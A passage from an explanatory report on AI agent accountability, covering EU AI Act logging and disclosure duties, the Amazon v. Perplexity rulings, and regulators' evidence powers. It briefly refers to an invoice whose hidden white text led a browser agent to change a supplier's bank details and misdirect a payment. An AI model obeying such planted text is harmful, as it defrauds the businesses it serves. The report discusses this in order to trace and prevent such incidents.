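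Providers must keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for deployers. Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under a six-month minimum, logs of the Australian portal incident described earlier would still have been kept when the agency discovered it after 84 days.

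Both duties apply only to logs "under their control". If the only transcript is on the AI supplier's servers and the employer never turned on an export, the employer may have no log to keep, and neither article requires it to obtain one.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Lawmakers said the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

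| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| Log events and keep the logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
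| Monitor the system and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same two dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 August 2026 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are also exempt, until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling software for screening job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting those rules. AI products change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long, but an investigator in 2028 would have to check a product's history before assuming that its provider had to keep logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

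### The missing standard

The Act leaves the technical detail of logging to standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their method is good enough.

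Two documents matter most for logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. No ISO standard for AI logging was final in May 2026, according to a developer's blog post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026). The prefix "pr" marks a European standard as a draft, and the Agent Audit Trail draft still used it in August. Neither document appears to have reached the Official Journal yet. Even after ISO publishes its standard, the presumption of conformity won't apply until the Commission accepts a European version.

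Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft, the proposed log format discussed earlier, wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logging capabilities to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. Article 12(2) contains only the three purposes above and doesn't mention standards. The phrase appears in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, so Sharif may have relied on the old text.

The draft also makes smaller errors. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12(1), though it comes from Articles 19 and 26. It treats recording each period of use as a general duty, though Article 12 requires this only for remote biometric identification. It wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for the whole life cycle of an AI system. It also says the logging duty starts in August 2026, though the amendments had postponed the duty about three weeks before the draft came out. These errors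 don't make the format a bad one, but a company that adopts it gains no presumption of compliance and should check the draft's legal claims against the Act.

### A browser assistant used for recruitment

Suppose an HR employee asks the browser's built-in agent to open 200 job applications, rank the applicants and reject the bottom half. Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment, particularly for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Three tests determine whether the agent counts as high-risk.

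1. **Did the supplier intend this use?** The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents describe. If the supplier advertises the assistant for screening applicants, it is selling a recruitment system.
2. **If not, did the employer change the purpose?** Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of that system.
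3. **Does an exception apply?** Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting applications to one file format. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their likely performance almost certainly counts as profiling.

A general-purpose assistant is not high-risk just because someone could use it to hire people. An employer that adopts the assistant as its normal way to screen applicants has probably changed its purpose, and would then have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. It is much less clear whether the employer has these duties if one employee uses it to screen applicants once, against company rules. The Act doesn't specify how much use amounts to a change of purpose, and the employer could argue that the employee wasn't acting under its authority.

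The answer determines who has to keep which log:

| Situation | The AI supplier's logging duty | The employer's logging duty |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sells the assistant for recruitment | Build in logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls |
| The employer turns a general assistant into a screening tool | None under Articles 12 and 19 for this use | Ensure the system can log, and keep the logs it controls |
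| Neither has given the assistant a high-risk purpose | None under these articles | None under these articles |

In the second row, the employer has the duty but the supplier holds the transcript. Once the employer becomes the provider of the system, the original supplier no longer counts as its provider. Under the European Union's amended Article 25, the supplier must then help the employer with technical documents, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably avoid this obligation by saying so in their terms. An employer that wants to use a general assistant for recruitment should first make sure its contract gives it access to the logs.

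Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them. These notices create useful records, and they alert applicants that there may be a log to ask about. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

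In the supplier case, the employee was updating a supplier's bank details. That is not an Annex III use, so the Act's logging duties wouldn't have applied to the agent even if they had already been in force.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies to many more systems, because it doesn't depend on high-risk classification. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. If an agent emails a supplier to ask about an invoice, the person who reads the email should presumably be able to tell that an AI sent it.

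Article 50 protects people, so it doesn't seem to require an agent to identify itself to a website. When the agent clicks Save in the accounting application, it interacts with a web server, not with anyone at the accounting company. The article also doesn't require an agent to name its principal, even to a person.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Like the content marks discussed earlier, these marks don't show who took an action.

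### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days. The limit drops to 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

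The provider must then investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is useful for agents because a routine update could otherwise remove the version that followed a hidden instruction.

A provider often learns of an incident from the customer deploying its system. A deployer that identifies an incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't hold the transcript, it may need the deployer's copy to establish whether its system was involved.

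Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear which providers have to report under it before then. The Commission also missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance and published a draft in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

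According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty doesn't depend on how a customer uses the model, so it could cover an incident with an ordinary browser agent. One misdirected payment would be unlikely to qualify, but an incident in which the same hidden text misdirected payments at hundreds of companies might.

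### How finance identifies algorithms

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when computer programs took over much of the trading on stock exchanges. Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each trade in the reports they send to their national regulator. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 contains two fields for this:

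- **Investment decision within firm** identifies who or what decided to buy or sell.
- **Execution within firm** identifies who or what decided how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange.

The firm identifies a person by a national identifier, such as a passport or tax number, and an algorithm by a code of up to 50 characters that the firm makes up. If a fund manager's program decides to buy 10,000 shares and a second program chooses where to buy them, the report might contain "VALUE-17" in the first field and "ROUTER-04" in the second. The firm must use a different code for each set of program code or trading strategy, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm.

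The rules also cover trades that a person and an algorithm both take part in executing. The firm must decide which had primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. Most proposals for AI agents handle this kind of shared work poorly. The result may be somewhat arbitrary in a close case, but setting the criteria in advance keeps the firm from choosing whichever answer suits it after a trade has gone wrong.

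A regulator that sees "VALUE-17" in thousands of suspicious trades can ask the firm what the program does and who is in charge of it. The code doesn't include this information, and it identifies the algorithm rather than a single run of it, so it would be closer to an agent's software version than to run 8841 in the accounting example.

This works because finance is a closed, licensed market. A firm needs permission to operate and has a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code unique to it. It reports in a common format, normally by the end of the next working day, to a regulator that can fine it or withdraw its licence. A made-up algorithm code is useful here because the regulator already knows which firm to ask about it. On the open web, anyone can run an agent without a licence, and no authority receives a report each time an agent fills in a form. The method would probably transfer best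 to other closed systems, such as an accounting platform that admits only registered companies. The platform could require each customer to assign a code to every agent and include the code whenever the agent changes bank details.

### American and British guidance

The United States has no general federal law that makes private companies log what their AI agents do. Federal agencies do have detailed rules, set out in NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Its control on audit records requires each record to establish what happened, when and where, the source and outcome, and the identity of any people or other entities involved. Another control, for the most sensitive systems, requires evidence that a person, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. That wording is older than today's AI agents but fits them well. An agency would have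 trouble meeting this requirement if its log showed only the employee's name for an agent's action.

NIST's work on agents still consists of projects and advice. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre proposed the agent identity project, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative aims to support industry standards and open protocols and to fund research on agent security and identity. Companies don't have to adopt the results, though regulators, courts and large customers often treat NIST's publications as a measure of reasonable care.

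Britain also relies mainly on guidance. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, calls on organisations that operate AI systems to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents. Data protection law is binding, however, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. An organisation that can't reconstruct its agent's actions will struggle to show that it met that responsibility.

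In spring 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It treats accountability as one of the main areas of risk with agents, partly because their logs can be hard to interpret. It recommends verified identities for agents and human approval for high-impact actions. Like the other documents, it gives companies good reasons to keep records, but a supplier whose payment is missing has no right under it to see them.

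### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025, after Perplexity refused to make Comet's assistant identify itself. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both laws concern access to a computer without permission, so the case raised the question of whether the customer or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

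On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, even though Amazon's customers had allowed the assistant to use their accounts.

The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

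1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and that word means a person or company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who gains access.
2. Access means entering the computer system itself.
3. Perplexity's servers only send instructions to the customer's computer, which does all the communicating with Amazon.
4. The customer therefore accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

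The court distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for shopping with an AI browser. According to Cooley, the judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing, including its cybersecurity concerns, and thought its argument that the assistant might not choose the best price for a customer was weak and abstract.

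On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case. According to MediaPost, the court wrote in its August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that its own servers contradicted. Server records could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on whose machines contacted Amazon.

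Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent couldn't see passwords. It had also declined to remove Amazon from the service. About three weeks later, Muse's requests began to carry signatures, though no public evidence connects the change to the dispute.

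### What the court did not decide

The August ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges assessed only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. McCarthy quotes them as saying that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including for torts (civil wrongs such as trespass). They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the customers who accept them, so unless Perplexity had also accepted them, Amazon would need a further argument to hold Perplexity responsible for a customer's breach.

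The outcome might differ for an agent with another design. Ropes & Gray advises developers that a system whose own servers contact a website may still count as gaining access. ChatGPT's cloud browser works this way. The ruling therefore protects local agents, which are the hardest to identify, more than cloud agents that sign their requests. It may encourage developers to choose the design that leaves websites with worse evidence.

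The court decided who accesses the website under two particular laws, but not whether an agent has to identify itself. Even if an agent is the customer's tool, a contract or a future statute could require it to do so.

### Whether an agent must declare itself

Amazon argues that agents should be disclosed because they come between a business and its customers. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that applications which buy things for other businesses' customers should "operate openly", and compared them to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. A shop that can't recognise agents can't easily investigate their mistakes or set different limits for them, and it can't warn customers when one product starts causing problems. The accounting company in the supplier case would have the same problem, and more reason for concern than a shop.

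The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, argues that the people operating the assistant are the ones visiting the site, and that people have long chosen their own software for doing so. It objects that large companies use the CFAA to bully newcomers whose tools give people new ways to use websites. EFF was arguing about the CFAA rather than against disclosure itself, but its concern applies to both. Amazon asked for identification partly so that it could block the assistant. Requiring agents to identify themselves would in effect require them to help sites block them, unless the law also limited when a site may refuse an agent.

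In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees merit on both sides and expects no easy answer. He says that if websites can set binding conditions on every visit, people may break the law unknowingly during ordinary browsing. But he also says that Amazon made its wishes very clear, and that website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Like Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the law protects people who communicate with a bot, so it is poorly suited to an agent that clicks through a shop's pages.

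A disclosure rule that depends on the agent's action would probably be better than a single rule for all visits. A website has little need to trace an agent that compares kettle prices, and identifying it mostly helps the site exclude it or profile its user. An agent that changes a bank account, however, can cause a loss that someone will later have to explain. A law could require agents to identify themselves when they take any of a short list of such actions, and forbid sites from refusing them solely because they did. Dishonest operators would ignore the law, but honest ones would no longer be at a disadvantage for identifying their agents.

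### What a regulator can demand, and from whom

Bengio and colleagues observe that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share responsibility for managing agents' risks. In the EU, several authorities also share supervision. The table shows who could request each part of the evidence if the browser agent were a high-risk system that had ranked job applicants and the December 2027 rules were in force.

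| Evidence | Who holds it | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's event log | The employer | The national market surveillance authority, as part of supervising a deployer |
| The browser's record of the agent | The employer or the browser's maker | The national authority for the employer; the AI Office for a maker that also supplies the agent and its model |
| The transcript | The AI supplier | The AI Office if the same group built the model and the agent; otherwise the national authority |
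| The log of the recruitment website | The website's owner | A data protection authority or a court, unless the owner also provides or deploys the AI system |

The amended Article 75 divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office is solely responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would cover Gemini in Chrome. If a company builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent. The AI Office's powers over a supplier don't extend to an unrelated employer that uses the product, so even a simple case may need two authorities to cooperate.

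Under the European Union's new Article 75a, the AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. A formal decision is binding, and the AI Office can charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records there, and order a company to explain its AI system and give access to it. Separately, when providers of high-risk systems receive a reasoned request from authorities, they must hand over the automatic logs they control.

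An order to retain data may be an investigator's most valuable power. It can stop a supplier from deleting a transcript while the authorities work out what they need, but it can't restore deleted data, and the procedure is slow. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can refer the case to the AI Office, which then has up to four months to say whether it will act. Where no six-month retention duty applies, a supplier that keeps data for 30 days could delete the evidence months before the answer arrives. The AI Office can impose penalties for up to five years after a breach, but the minimum retention period for the logs that might prove it is only six months.

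An equality authority investigating the applicants' rejection could request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The applicants can also complain to an authority. However, the AI Office may use the information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act, so the applicants can't count on the Office for evidence to support a compensation claim.

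American investigators and litigants rely on more general powers. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices, and a party to a federal lawsuit can subpoena records from companies outside the dispute. Once a company should expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, and a court can penalise it for losing them. Investigators and litigants could use these powers to obtain records from the device, the browser's maker, the AI supplier and the website, but each holder can object that a request is too broad or that another law protects the data.

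In the supplier case, the AI Act would give a regulator little reason to demand the transcript, since changing bank details is not a high-risk use. A data protection authority could ask for the records because they contain the employee's personal data, but its job is to check how companies handled that data, not to find the money. The police have a stronger reason to ask for them, because someone put white text on an invoice to steal a payment. The supplier could also sue its customer for the unpaid bill and ask the court to order disclosure. Either way, as soon as the payment is missed, the supplier or its lawyer should write to the employer, the AI supplier and the accounting company, asking each to preserve its records for the day of the change.
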